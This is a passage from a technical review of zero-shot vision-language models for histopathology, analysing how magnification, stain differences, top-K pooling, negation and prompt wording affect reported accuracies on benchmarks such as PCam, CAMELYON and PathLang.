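Its image embeddings held up much better. Zheng and colleagues also looked up the five most similar images for each lung patch and counted how often all five shared its class. This happened for 94.8% of the original images and 74.4% of the most blurred ones, compared with about 23% for random neighbours. Blur had shifted the embeddings so that the prompts no longer separated the classes, but the classes were still largely distinct. CLIP shows the same pattern on PCam, where a probe succeeds and the prompts fail.

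When Zheng and colleagues shrank images by 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, PathCLIP's accuracy on the lung patches was 71.5%, 61.8%, 42.1% and 22.4% respectively. A PCam patch enlarged to 224 pixels has the detail of an image shrunk by 57%, so a model trained on sharp 224-pixel images might lose a similar amount of accuracy. The comparison is loose because PathCLIP and CLIP were trained on different images and the lung patches have a different magnification from PCam's.

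Part of the reported loss may come from a processing step, such as an extra resizing, that all the altered images went through and the originals skipped. On the bone test, the mildest changes in brightness, contrast, blur, resolution and saturation all gave between 62.8% and 63.7%, about 6 points below the originals. Five such different changes are unlikely to do nearly identical damage. The falls on the lung test are much too large for this to explain.

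### Training at several magnifications

Training a model on several magnifications should help if it fails because it has learned tissue at only one. *Multi-Resolution Pathology-Language Pre-training Model with Text-Guided Visual Representation* (Albastaki, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) first measures how much magnification matters by fine-tuning existing pathology models separately at 5×, 10×, 20× and 40× and testing them zero-shot on seven datasets. Training at 20× gave the best result in 13 of 14 comparisons, and 5× and 40× usually came third or last.

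They then built MR-PLIP, which trains on all four magnifications together. They took 20 patches at 5× from each of 20,000 slides, and cut each patch into 4 at 10×, 16 at 20× and 64 at 40×. Each 5× patch and the smaller patches cut from it form a family of 85, for a total of 34 million patches. A pathology chat model, Quilt-LLaVA, wrote a description of every patch.

Training has two new parts. The first matches each patch to the nine words with the closest embeddings among all the descriptions in its family, so a word from the description of a 5× view can be matched to a 40× patch and vice versa. The second pulls the representation of each patch towards those of the smaller patches cut from it, so that the representations of close-up views include some information about their surroundings.

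The table shows zero-shot results as weighted F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size). CPLIP is another model trained on pathology data, and the CAMELYON results are for whole slides.

| Test | CONCH | QuiltNet | CPLIP | MR-PLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCam | 0.578 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.635 |
| CAMELYON16 | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| CAMELYON17 | 0.501 | 0.489 | 0.518 | 0.581 |

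MR-PLIP leads on all three, by 3 to 6 points, but the CLIP baseline is odd. Albastaki and colleagues give CLIP a score of 0.255 on PCam, which on a balanced two-class test implies an accuracy of 26% to 34%. Radford and colleagues never got below 48.1% from any CLIP version. With accuracy that far below chance, either the model must be ranking patches in reverse or something in the evaluation differs.

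The ablations, in which the team removed parts of its own method, are more trustworthy. When the team matched patches across magnifications without regard to which patch had been cut from which, the score on CAMELYON16, a lymph node test, fell from 0.664 to 0.610, and the average over six tests fell by about 5 points. Removing both new parts of the training lowered the average by about 9 points. Linking the magnifications therefore helps, but lymph nodes remain hard to classify.

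MR-PLIP also shows that good image features don't guarantee good zero-shot classification. Its image encoder is UNI, and a linear probe on its features gets 95.5% on PCam. With text prompts instead of a probe trained on labels, the same model has an F1 score of 0.635.

### Encoders that learn from tissue alone

UNI belongs to a family of encoders trained without captions. Most use DINOv2, which trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. The method needs no labels or text, so developers can use every slide in a hospital archive. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists training sets of over 100 million patches from 100,426 slides for UNI, 1.3 billion from 171,189 slides for Prov-GigaPath and about 2 billion from 1.5 million slides for Virchow.

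Karasikov and colleagues used the eva benchmark to compare such encoders on PCam, once with the full training set and once with only ten labelled patches per class, averaged over 50 random draws. Eva normally averages five runs, according to its *Leaderboards* page. The Atlas 2 result comes from *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmark.

| Encoder | Training slides | Probe, all labels (%) | Probe, 20 labelled patches (%) |
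|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 2 | 5.5 million | 96.1 | – |
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | 95.1 | 88.5 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 94.4 | 85.3 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 93.8 | 83.5 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 93.7 | 83.3 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 93.1 | 80.3 |
| DINOv2 trained on photographs | 0 | 88.1 | 72.1 |
| Same network before training | 0 | 76.3 | 65.2 |

The bottom row is for a network that has apparently learned nothing. It still turns pixels into numbers that vary with colour and texture, and a probe on those numbers gets 76.3%, which is 11 points more than the best of the nine CLIP versions got with prompts.

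The error budget for PCam left open whether CLIP's features or the linear classifier limits the CLIP probe to 85.6%. A linear probe on Atlas 2's features gets 96.1%, so at least 10.5 points of the CLIP probe's error are due to CLIP's features. The CLIP probe misclassifies about 4,700 patches, and the Atlas 2 probe about 1,300. Atlas 2 uses the same 96-pixel patches, so they contain enough detail to classify about 96% of them correctly.

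Better features also greatly reduce the number of labels a probe needs. A probe on UNI-2's features reaches 88.5% with 20 labelled patches, while one on CLIP's features reaches only 63% with about 30. A laboratory that can label 20 patches would therefore do much better with a probe on UNI-2's features than with any CLIP prompt.

The number of training slides matters surprisingly little on PCam. Midnight-12k trained on 12,000 slides and comes within a point of Virchow2, which trained on 3.1 million. The benchmark may be too easy to reveal what the extra slides add to these encoders.

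### Colours that differ between hospitals

Laboratories mix dyes differently and scanners record colour differently, so the same tissue can look pinker or bluer depending on where it was processed. If this moves all of a hospital's image embeddings in one direction, it shifts the zero-shot cut-off for that hospital. Testing on PCam can't reveal this problem because its training and test slides come from the same two hospitals.

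Alber and colleagues report a robustness index, computed on CAMELYON slides, that measures how far embeddings reflect biology rather than technical differences. Atlas 2 scores 94.0, Virchow2 79.9, UNI 14.5 and another tissue encoder, Phikon-v2, 1.9. UNI scores far below Virchow2 on this index even though both reach 93.9% on PCam in this comparison. If most of the cancer slides in a training set came from one hospital, a probe on UNI's features could partly learn to recognise the hospital.

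Zero-shot performance also varies between hospitals. In *Zero-shot segmentation of skin tumors in whole-slide images...*, Moreno, Meseguer and colleagues (2025) used two pathology-trained models, CONCH and KEEP, to outline benign muscle tumours on 90 skin slides from two Spanish hospitals. They compared every patch with a set of tumour prompts and a set of normal prompts. The overlap with pathologists' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86 at the first hospital and 0.78 at the second. At the second hospital the models found slightly more of the tumour (97% against 93%) but also marked much more healthy tissue. A shifted cut-off would produce this pattern.

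On 40 slides of cancer that had spread to the skin, the overlap fell to 0.57 for CONCH and 0.70 for KEEP. Moreno and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that consists mostly of primary tumours. Their test can't separate that cause from others, because all 40 slides came from the lower-scoring hospital and the prompts were vaguer.

### From patches to a slide: top-K pooling

Pathologists diagnose slides, not patches. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Language Pretrained Multiple Instance Zero-Shot Transfer for Histopathology Images*, introduced the first zero-shot method for whole slides, called MI-Zero. It works as follows:

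1. Cut the tissue on the slide into $N$ patches (256 pixels wide, at 20×) and compute an embedding $u_i$ for each.
2. Write a prompt for each class $c$ and compute its embedding $w_c$.
3. Take the cosine $u_i \cdot w_c$ for every patch and every prompt.
4. For each class, average the $K$ highest cosines:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top}_K(c)} u_i \cdot w_c$$

5. Give the slide the class with the highest $S_c$.

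The top $K$ patches are chosen separately for each class, so different diagnoses are usually scored on different patches. None of the steps has trainable weights. The simplest alternative, averaging over all $N$ patches, lets fat, debris and normal tissue dilute the score.

Lu and colleagues tested how well MI-Zero could distinguish subtypes of breast cancer (200 slides), lung cancer (200) and kidney cancer (150) on slides from their own hospital. They had trained the model on 33,480 image-caption pairs. For comparison, they trained a conventional slide classifier on labelled public slides, using either all of them (739 to 838 per task) or 1%.

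A year later, the same group applied top-K pooling with CONCH, a model trained on 1.17 million image-text pairs. *A visual-language foundation model for computational pathology* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used different test slides from a public collection: 150 for breast, 150 for lung and 225 for kidney. The scores in the table are balanced accuracies.

| Method | Test slides | Breast (%) | Lung (%) | Kidney (%) |
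|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, top-K | own hospital | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| MI-Zero, average of all patches | own hospital | 62.0 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| MI-Zero, top-K | own hospital | 67.3 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Classifier trained on 1% of labels | own hospital | 51.0 | 70.9 | 55.7 |
| Classifier trained on all labels | own hospital | 84.3 | 89.3 | 85.5 |
| PLIP, top-K | public | 50.7 | 78.7 | 80.4 |
| CONCH, top-K | public | 91.3 | 90.7 | 90.2 |

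CLIP scored exactly at chance on the three tests, which had two, two and three classes. This suggests that it gave every slide in a test the same label. Top-K pooling beat plain averaging by about 9 points, but this margin is somewhat inflated because Lu and colleagues tried $K$ = 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 and reported whichever did best on the test slides. Plain averaging has no equivalent setting to choose.

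CONCH was a large improvement, particularly on breast cancer, where PLIP did no better than guessing. But on 30 kinds of rare brain tumour, CONCH got only 37.1% with prompts, compared with 68.2% when Lu and colleagues trained a slide classifier on its features.

Subtyping also suits top-K pooling unusually well because every slide contains cancer, typically a lot of it, and the task is only to identify its type. Normal patches tend to score low for all the prompts and so are excluded from the pool. Searching a lymph node for metastases differs because most patches are normal and many slides contain no cancer.

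### The arithmetic of a rare finding

Suppose a slide has 10,000 tissue patches, 50 of which contain tumour. If the patches are the size of PCam's, those 50 would form a deposit about 0.7 mm across, a micro-metastasis. Suppose also that a classifier is right on 89% of tumour patches and 89% of normal ones, about as accurate as the best supervised network Veeling and colleagues trained on PCam.

| | Tumour patches | Normal patches |
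|---|---|---|
| On the slide | 50 | 9,950 |
| Flagged as tumour | 45 | 1,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 8,855 |

The classifier flags about 1,140 patches, and only 45 of them, or 4%, are tumour. On PCam, 89% of the patches flagged by the same classifier would be tumour, because half the patches there are positive.

Counting the flagged patches doesn't help either, because a healthy slide of the same size would have about 1,100, only 40 fewer. If the false-alarm rate varied between slides by even one percentage point, for example because of a darker stain, the count would change by 100. For half of the flagged patches to be tumour, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 11% to about 0.45%.

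Performance on normal tissue therefore matters far more than it appears to on a balanced test. Zhang and colleagues list the underrepresentation of normal tissue and benign lesions among the main problems of current pathology models.

### What top-K pooling can rescue

Top-K pooling uses only the highest scores, where tumour patches should be concentrated, instead of applying the cut-off. The table shows how many tumour patches would be among the top $K$ on the example slide if the scores of tumour and normal patches followed two bell curves of equal width. The centres of the curves are 2.45 standard deviations apart for a classifier that is 89% right on both kinds of patch, and 0.66 apart for one that is 63% right, like CLIP's best overall model on PCam.

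| $K$ | Tumour patches in the top $K$, 89% classifier | Tumour patches in the top $K$, 63% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 19 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.4 |

Top-K pooling helps a good deal with the better classifier. Most of the ten highest-scoring patches are tumour, although only 4% of all flagged patches are, and a pathologist could check those ten in a minute. With the 63% classifier, the top ten would usually contain no tumour, because pooling can only concentrate a signal that the patch scores already have.

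The bell curves also make the method look better than it is, because they assume that false alarms are independent. A real lymph node has structures that a classifier mislabels as cancer, and one such structure can give ten neighbouring patches high scores. Small deposits are another problem, because if a slide has only two tumour patches, at least eight of the top ten are normal, however good the classifier is.

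The remaining difficulty is the rule for choosing a class. MI-Zero compares the tumour prompt's top $K$ with the normal prompt's top $K$. A slide with a metastasis still has thousands of normal patches, and the best of them match the normal prompt as well as those on a healthy slide do. The slide therefore matches both prompts well, and the predicted class depends largely on how high each prompt's cosines tend to be. In the CONCH paper, Lu and colleagues warn that the method may not work for telling tumour from normal slides, since a single tumour region is enough to make a slide positive. They suggest changing the pooling rule. One option is to use only the tumour prompt and set a cut-off, but choosing the cut-off requires some labelled slides.

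CONCH's results on CAMELYON16 fit this account. Albastaki and colleagues measured a weighted F1 score of 0.538 with prompts and top-K pooling. When they used slide labels to train a classifier that learns how much weight to give each patch, the score on the same CONCH features was 0.902.

Even a trained classifier needs enough patches from the slide. To save computing time, the eva benchmark uses at most 1,000 randomly chosen patches from each CAMELYON16 slide. On the example slide, this sample would include about five of the 50 tumour patches, and it would completely miss a deposit of only five patches 59% of the time. Alber and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 84.1% for UNI on CAMELYON16 under eva's protocol, while Albastaki and colleagues report 95.7% in their tests, though the two evaluations may differ in other ways.

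## How the wording of a diagnosis changes the answer

If wording explains most of the 31-point difference between BiomedCLIP's two PCam scores, a user may be able to fix some of the failures on tissue by rewording the prompt, without any new training. But without labelled images, a user can't tell which of two sensible prompts works better, and the prompting techniques that help on everyday photographs are much less dependable on tissue.

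### What templates and averaging can repair

Using prompt templates and averaging across several of them raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. Both methods rely on the text encoder having already learned the class. A few extra words can then clarify whether "crane" means the bird or the machine. "Metastasis" has only one relevant meaning, but CLIP's training data probably included few tissue images captioned with the word, so a template is unlikely to help much.

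Averaging has a similar limit. Take the difference between a tumour prompt and a healthy prompt, and measure how far it points in the direction in which cancer moves the image embedding. For wording $j$, write this as $m + e_j$, where $m$ is common to all wordings and $e_j$ is an accident of this one. The average over $n$ wordings is

$$m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

If the accidents are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ and leaves $m$ unchanged. The table shows how often the result has the correct sign for accidents with a standard deviation of 0.4. The numbers are illustrative.

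| Common part $m$ | One wording | Nine wordings averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 93% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.2 | 31% | 7% |

Averaging over several wordings helps when the text encoder represents the diagnosis roughly correctly, does nothing when its representation is unrelated to the diagnosis, and does harm when it makes the same error across wordings. Averaging also doesn't correct a cut-off that is consistently wrong. If most wordings place the healthy prompt closer than the tumour prompt to every slide, their average will too, and the model will classify every slide as healthy.

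### Classes defined by absence

In a cancer test, one of the classes is usually the absence of something, and image-text models handle absence badly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In one of its tasks, a model has to pick the one true description of an image from four. Some of the true descriptions state what is present ("This image includes A"), and others state what is absent ("This image does not include B").

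On a set of everyday photographs, CLIP got 82% of the affirmative questions right but only 3% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 25%. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP-type models give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding. Shown a dog, such a model therefore chooses a sentence that mentions a dog, even "This image does not include a dog", over a true sentence saying there is no cat.

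Larger image encoders and newer models such as SigLIP didn't help. Fine-tuning on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28% according to the paper's abstract, or 40% according to its introduction.

In the control task of the X-ray test, the model chose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" (a hazy area) and "This image shows Atelectasis" (partly collapsed lung). In the negation task, it chose between "shows" and "does not show" lung opacity. Accuracy fell from the control to the negation task by 15.8% for BiomedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. CONCH was trained on tissue images, so its X-ray result is weak evidence about its use in pathology, but it suggests that its text encoder had learned little about "not" from expert captions.

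Later work on medical models found the same problem with negation. *NAST* (2026) tested seven of them, including BiomedCLIP, on pairs of question sets with the same structure and clinical meaning, one affirmative and one negated. All seven did worse on the negated set. Models that answer questions in words have the problem too. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of these on 7,379 two-choice questions, and performance dropped substantially when the questions contained a negation. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose, so scale may eventually help that type of model.

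A common method of zero-shot diagnosis depends on negation. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes how CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, scores each disease by comparing the image with a positive and a negative prompt. If the text encoder is mostly insensitive to "no", the two prompts have almost the same embedding. The classifier then relies entirely on a small difference between them that may be unrelated to the disease.

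Healthy lymph nodes have a characteristic appearance, so a prompt can describe them without a negation. The results below suggest that the benefit of doing so is uncertain.

### PathLang: the same slides in different words

The fullest test of wording in pathology is PathLang, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, who kept the slides and labels fixed and changed only the diagnostic text. Six pathologists from two countries wrote and checked the prompts. The benchmark covers BiomedCLIP and eight models trained on pathology, including the newer MUSK, Patho-CLIP and PathGen-CLIP, which Sun and colleagues trained.

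The five slide collections are CAMELYON16 (399 slides, metastasis or normal), CAMELYON17 (499 slides, four stages of lymph-node spread), PANDA (10,609 prostate slides, six grades), UniToPatho (237 colon slides, six kinds of tissue) and TCGA-GBMLGG (1,335 brain tumours, two types). For each slide, Cheng and colleagues used a form of top-K pooling, averaging the embeddings of the patches most similar to a prompt and comparing the average with the prompts.

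Each class first had a single standard prompt. For CAMELYON16, these were "A benign lymph node with intact architecture and no metastatic carcinoma" and a sentence about metastatic carcinoma forming "disruptive nests or clusters". Both prompts mention metastatic carcinoma, so a text encoder that ignores "no" misses one of the main differences.

| Model | CAMELYON16 accuracy (%) | CAMELYON16 AUC | CAMELYON17 accuracy (%) |
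|---|---|---|---|
| QuiltNet | 40.2 | 0.561 | 7.2 |
| MI-Zero | 40.7 | 0.461 | 17.6 |
| PLIP | 56.1 | 0.565 | 32.3 |
| CONCH | 57.8 | 0.527 | 62.9 |
| PathGen-CLIP | 60.4 | 0.556 | 8.6 |
| MUSK | 60.7 | 0.624 | 29.3 |
| BiomedCLIP | 61.2 | 0.505 | 55.7 |
| KEEP | 63.3 | 0.575 | 60.5 |
| Patho-CLIP | 63.9 | 0.545 | 47.7 |
| Every slide gets the commonest label | about 60 | 0.5 | about 63.5 |

About 60% of the CAMELYON16 slides are normal, so always answering "normal" would beat four of the nine models. The best model, Patho-CLIP, beats that baseline by about 4 percentage points, or about 16 slides. On CAMELYON17, none of the nine beats answering "negative" every time.

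The AUCs are hardly better. With this many slides, random scores would typically give an AUC within 0.03 of 0.5. MUSK is clearly above that range, KEEP is somewhat above it, and the rest are hard to tell from chance. Cheng and colleagues computed the AUC from the similarity to the metastasis prompt alone, so a badly worded prompt for the normal class can't explain the low AUCs. QuiltNet has the lowest accuracy but a slightly higher AUC than Patho-CLIP, which has the highest accuracy.

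QuiltNet's 40.2% is what a model would get by labelling every slide "metastasis", and its F1 score is consistent with that. Its 7.2% on CAMELYON17 is consistent with giving all 499 slides the same rare label.

### Five ways to say the same thing

Cheng and colleagues then replaced the standard prompts with five pairs of short phrases that a pathologist would treat as equivalent. The table shows accuracy on CAMELYON16 for four of the models.

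| Normal class | Metastasis class | QuiltNet (%) | CONCH (%) | Patho-CLIP (%) | KEEP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign normal lymph node | Metastatic carcinoma involving lymph node | 40.2 | 42.0 | 57.3 | 62.8 |
| Histologically normal lymph node | Sentinel node involved by carcinoma | 44.0 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 62.6 |
| Lymph node without metastatic carcinoma | Nodal metastatic carcinoma | 59.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 59.8 |
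| Non-neoplastic nodal tissue | Lymph node with metastatic carcinoma | 58.5 | 44.0 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| Uninvolved lymph node | Metastatic epithelial tumor in sentinel node | 40.2 | 40.2 | 61.6 | 61.3 |

Most of the scores are near 40% or 60%, the two values a model gets by giving every slide the same label. Changing the wording mostly moves a model from one of these scores to the other. Across the five wordings, QuiltNet, BiomedCLIP and MI-Zero each changed the label of every slide at least once.

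KEEP and CONCH look much steadier, giving the same label under all five wordings for 78.1% and 72.4% of slides, respectively. But KEEP's accuracy stays near 60% and CONCH's near 40%. Whatever the wording, KEEP seems to call nearly every slide normal and CONCH nearly every slide cancerous, so their consistency may not reflect any ability to tell the two apart.

To correct for this, Cheng and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often the answers disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

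$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. On the five paraphrases, KEEP scores 0.225, MUSK scores 0.055, and the other seven models score below zero.

A second experiment shows how negative values of alpha can arise. It used four prompts of different lengths, from the single words "Normal" and "Metastasis" to a full clinical sentence, and QuiltNet scored 40.2%, 40.2%, 59.8% and 40.2%. If three prompts labelled every slide "metastasis" and the other labelled every slide "normal", half of the pairs of answers for each slide would disagree, compared with 37.5% expected by chance from a mix of 75% and 25%. Alpha would then be $1 - 0.5/0.375 = -0.333$, which is the reported value. QuiltNet's answer depended only on the prompt, not on the slide.

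KEEP reached the highest CAMELYON16 accuracy in all these experiments, 65.6%, with the single words "Normal" and "Metastasis" as prompts. Pathologists' carefully worded sentences gave lower accuracy. CONCH scored 59.8% with short prompts, which is what it would get by answering "normal" every time, although Cheng and colleagues say it performs well with them.

Negation doesn't stand out as the cause here. Averaged over the nine models, the wording with "without metastatic carcinoma" and the one with "Benign normal lymph node" both scored 52.6%. This suggests that removing "no" and "without" from the prompts wouldn't fix the models' poor performance, but it is a weak test because the metastasis phrase also changed and so many of the models ignored the slides.

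### Averaging nine prompts

Cheng and colleagues compared the average of all nine prompts (five paraphrases and four lengths) with a single prompt drawn at random. They give the change as a percentage of the single-prompt accuracy. I converted this to an accuracy for CAMELYON17 in the last column.

| Model | One random prompt (%) | Relative change with nine | Nine prompts averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
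| MUSK | 27.2 | +120.4% | 59.9 |
| BiomedCLIP | 36.3 | +75.0% | 63.5 |
| KEEP | 41.7 | +20.3% | 50.2 |
| PLIP | 22.9 | −28.3% | 16.4 |
| MI-Zero | 18.9 | −37.4% | 11.8 |
| QuiltNet | 16.5 | −56.2% | 7.2 |
| CONCH | 32.3 | −60.3% | 12.8 |
| Patho-CLIP | 21.0 | −65.7% | 7.2 |
| PathGen-CLIP | 29.8 | −71.8% | 8.4 |

BiomedCLIP's 75% gain takes it to 63.5%, the score a model would get by calling every slide negative. QuiltNet and Patho-CLIP both end at 7.2%, the score for giving every slide the same rare label. Averaging over wordings removed the effect of individual wordings but left a fixed preference for one class, so accuracy depends on how common that class is.

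Results on the other collections are mixed. Averaging helped eight of the nine models on the brain tumours, by up to 23%, but hurt seven of the nine on the colon slides. A user could not tell from the unlabelled slides whether averaging would help or hurt.

### Alignment is not separation

A slide can match a wrong description as closely as the right one, so Cheng and colleagues measure alignment and separation with different scores. Let $S_{i,c}$ be the cosine between slide $i$ and the prompt for class $c$, and let $y_i$ be the slide's true class. They compute

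$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_{i,y_i} \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(S_{i,y_i} - \max_{c \neq y_i} S_{i,c}\right)$$

Alignment measures how well slides match the right prompt, and the gap measures how much better they match it than the closest wrong prompt. On CAMELYON17, KEEP has a respectable alignment of 0.215 but a gap of −0.028, the worst of the nine, so on average a slide matches the prompt for a wrong stage better than the prompt for its own. This makes sense if the model has mostly recognised a lymph node, because the prompts for all four stages mention one.

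In the retrieval experiments, KEEP picked the correct diagnosis for CAMELYON17 slides 95.0% of the time from a list made up largely of diagnoses from other organs, but 33.5% of the time when the list contained the labels of all five collections, including the other lymph-node stages. QuiltNet's accuracy on the colon slides fell from 100% to 13.9%. These results also suggest that the models are much better at recognising the organ than at identifying what is wrong with it.

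I'm less convinced that the gap measures separation. Suppose a model puts every CAMELYON16 slide closer to the normal prompt by the same amount $\delta$. The 60% of slides that are normal contribute $+\delta$ and the other 40% contribute $-\delta$, so the average gap is $+0.2\delta$ even though the model can't tell the slides apart. Cheng and colleagues take Patho-CLIP's positive gaps on all five collections as a sign of better separation, but a preference for common classes could produce some of that.

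### How much of this is really the wording?

The headline accuracies are optimistic because Cheng and colleagues used the test labels to choose how to pool patches, which a hospital without labels couldn't do. For each model and collection, they tried five settings (the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of patches, or all of them) and reported the best accuracy. They acknowledge this and describe the results as a reference, not as an estimate of performance in use.

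Pooling also interferes with the comparison of wordings. The clinical sentences in the length experiment are identical to the standard prompts of the main test, so the two experiments should agree. But on CAMELYON17, KEEP scored 60.5% in one and 7.6% in the other, and CONCH scored 62.9% and 45.5%. The obvious explanation is the pooling setting, which Cheng and colleagues chose separately for each experiment. It may not fully explain the differences, because PLIP scored 4 points higher on CAMELYON16 in the length experiment than in the main test, where the setting was supposed to be the best for that prompt.

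The instability remains when the pooling is fixed. With a plain average over all patches, which depends on neither prompts nor labels, alpha on the paraphrases was negative for 35 of the 45 combinations of model and collection. With the top 1% of patches, it was negative for 31. So the sensitivity to wording is real, but we can't measure its size from a single pair of scores.

There is a further problem with CAMELYON16 in particular. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models are visually strong and linguistically fragile. One of their experiments uses no text prompts as queries. It looks up the most similar slide and checks whether it has the same label. On the brain tumours this works 85% to 93% of the time, against 44% to 61% for the prompts, so there the images hold information that the prompts miss. (Some of the matches may be slides from the same patient, which would flatter the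 images.)

On CAMELYON16, a slide's nearest neighbour has the same label 47.5% to 55.9% of the time, while a random slide would match $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. After pooling, the slide embeddings barely reflect whether there is a metastasis, and rewording the prompt cannot recover that information. The lymph-node results therefore overstate how much language is to blame, and the brain-tumour results are better evidence for Cheng and colleagues' conclusion.

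### Higher scores for the same models

KEEP's developers report much better results than an AUC of 0.575. *Knowledge-enhanced Pretraining for Vision-language Pathology Foundation Model on Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that KEEP finds 89.8% of cancerous slides while wrongly flagging 5% of normal ones, averaged over seven collections. Its AUC is 0.99 or higher on the lung and skin collections.

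Those collections contain primary tumours from organs such as the lung, kidney and pancreas, with 75 cancerous and 75 normal slides in each. Zhou and colleagues classify every patch and use the share classified as tumour as the slide's score. This works well when the tumour is large. With a classifier that is right on 89% of patches, a slide that is half tumour would have 50% of its patches flagged, against 11% for a normal slide. A lymph node slide with a small metastasis would have nearly the same share flagged as a normal slide.

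Zhou and colleagues did use CAMELYON16, but for a different task. They took 48 test slides with metastases and asked the models to outline the tumour, which fills less than 1% of the tissue. KEEP's overlap with the true outlines was 6.8 points better than CONCH's. That setup avoids several of PathLang's difficulties:

- The slides all contain cancer, so the model never has to decide whether there is any.
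- Each patch gets its own score, so pooling can't bury a small deposit.
- The class embeddings are averages of 50 prompts.
- The cut-off comes from the best point on each collection's own ROC curve, which requires labels.

A clean-up step that deletes small isolated regions added another 9 points. So KEEP can find tumour patches better than competing models and still fail to sort whole lymph-node slides.

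PathGen-CLIP's high slide-level scores on CAMELYON16 and CAMELYON17 came from a slide classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on labelled slides, using a frozen image encoder. The text encoder and its prompts were not used. The closest thing to a competing zero-shot result is the CAMELYON16 test by MR-PLIP's developers. Their scores for CONCH and MR-PLIP are better than PathLang's results, but not by enough to be useful, and the two teams used different prompts and measures.

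### Letting labelled slides replace the prompts

Zhou and colleagues list the dependence on prompts among KEEP's limitations and suggest learning the prompt from a few example slides. Others already use labels, sometimes while still calling the method zero-shot classification. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Embeddings for Zero-Shot Learning in Histopathology Images*, Rahaman, Millar and Meijering (2025) had GPT-4 suggest synonyms and clinical descriptions for each class. After people screened the suggestions, Rahaman and colleagues measured each prompt's accuracy on labelled validation images and averaged the best prompts for each class. CONCH's weights stay fixed, but a user with a new task would need labelled images to repeat the procedure, and could also use those images to fit a probe.

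Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2024), in *MI-VisionShot*, go further and replace the prompts in the final comparison. They first used PLIP to sort 923 kidney cancer slides into three subtypes with each of 50 sets of prompts. Balanced accuracy averaged 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points between sets, so two users with equally reasonable prompts could easily end up 10 points apart.

Their method works as follows:

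1. Take a few labelled slides of each subtype (2, 4, 8 or 16).
2. On each slide, find the 200 patches most similar to the prompt for its subtype, and average their embeddings.
3. Average the results over the slides of a subtype. This gives a prototype, which takes the place of the prompt embedding.
4. For a new slide, average the embeddings of all its patches and choose the subtype with the most similar prototype.

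The method does not retrain PLIP. With two slides per subtype it reached 71.8%, about the same as the average prompt set, and with 16 it reached 80.0%. The standard deviation across five random choices of slides was 2.8 points with two slides per subtype and 1.3 with 16. With two slides per subtype, prototypes made from patches picked with the prompts scored 8.2 points higher than prototypes made from all the patches.

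The comparison is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. First, the prompt-only baseline averaged over every patch, which is a weak form of pooling. In the CONCH paper, PLIP reached 80.4% on a different sample of kidney slides with top-K pooling and no labels. Second, the measured spread comes from changing the example slides, not the prompts. Prompts still choose the patches in step 2, and Meseguer and colleagues don't report how much the result would vary across the 50 prompt sets there.

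The method is also a poor fit for lymph nodes. A new slide has no label to show which prompt should choose its patches, so step 4 has to average over all the patches. That is fine for a kidney tumour that fills much of the slide, but in a lymph node with 50 tumour patches out of 10,000, the tumour would make up 0.5% of the average.

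## What training on expert captions repairs

Most pathology-trained models use the same kind of encoders and the same loss as CLIP, but are trained on tissue images with captions from people who know pathology. If CLIP fails on PCam because it had too little expert language to learn from, these models should succeed, but only some do. Their training data came from different sources, so comparing them is a rough natural experiment on which kind of expert signal helps.

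### Where the images and words came from

PLIP was trained mostly on Twitter posts in which pathologists share cases for colleagues to discuss, and QuiltNet mostly on YouTube videos. Ikezogwo and colleagues searched for teaching channels in 18 subspecialties and kept 4,504 videos, totalling 1,087 hours, in which a pathologist moves around a slide while describing it. Software picked out the moments when the picture held still, a speech recogniser transcribed the narration, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 corrected medical terms and extracted the sentences that describe the tissue. They paired a sentence with a picture if the sentence's keywords came up in the narration at about the time the picture was shown.

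This produced 437,878 images and 802,144 pieces of text, with full captions averaging 23 words. Adding pairs from Twitter, research papers and LAION brought the total to about a million. The team estimated automatically that most of the video images are at 10× magnification or lower, so QuiltNet's poor performance on PCam can't be due to a shortage of images at PCam's scale.

PathCLIP was trained mainly on images and captions from research papers. *PathAsst* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) started with 15 million image-text pairs from PubMed, a public archive of medical literature. A filter trained on 20,000 hand-labelled images found only about 135,000 pathology images among them. Many were figures with several panels, so the team split them into separate images. ChatGPT divided the captions to match and removed details that a picture can't show, such as the patient's age, and PLIP paired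 each panel with its text. The final set has 207,000 pairs, only about 2,000 of them from guideline books.

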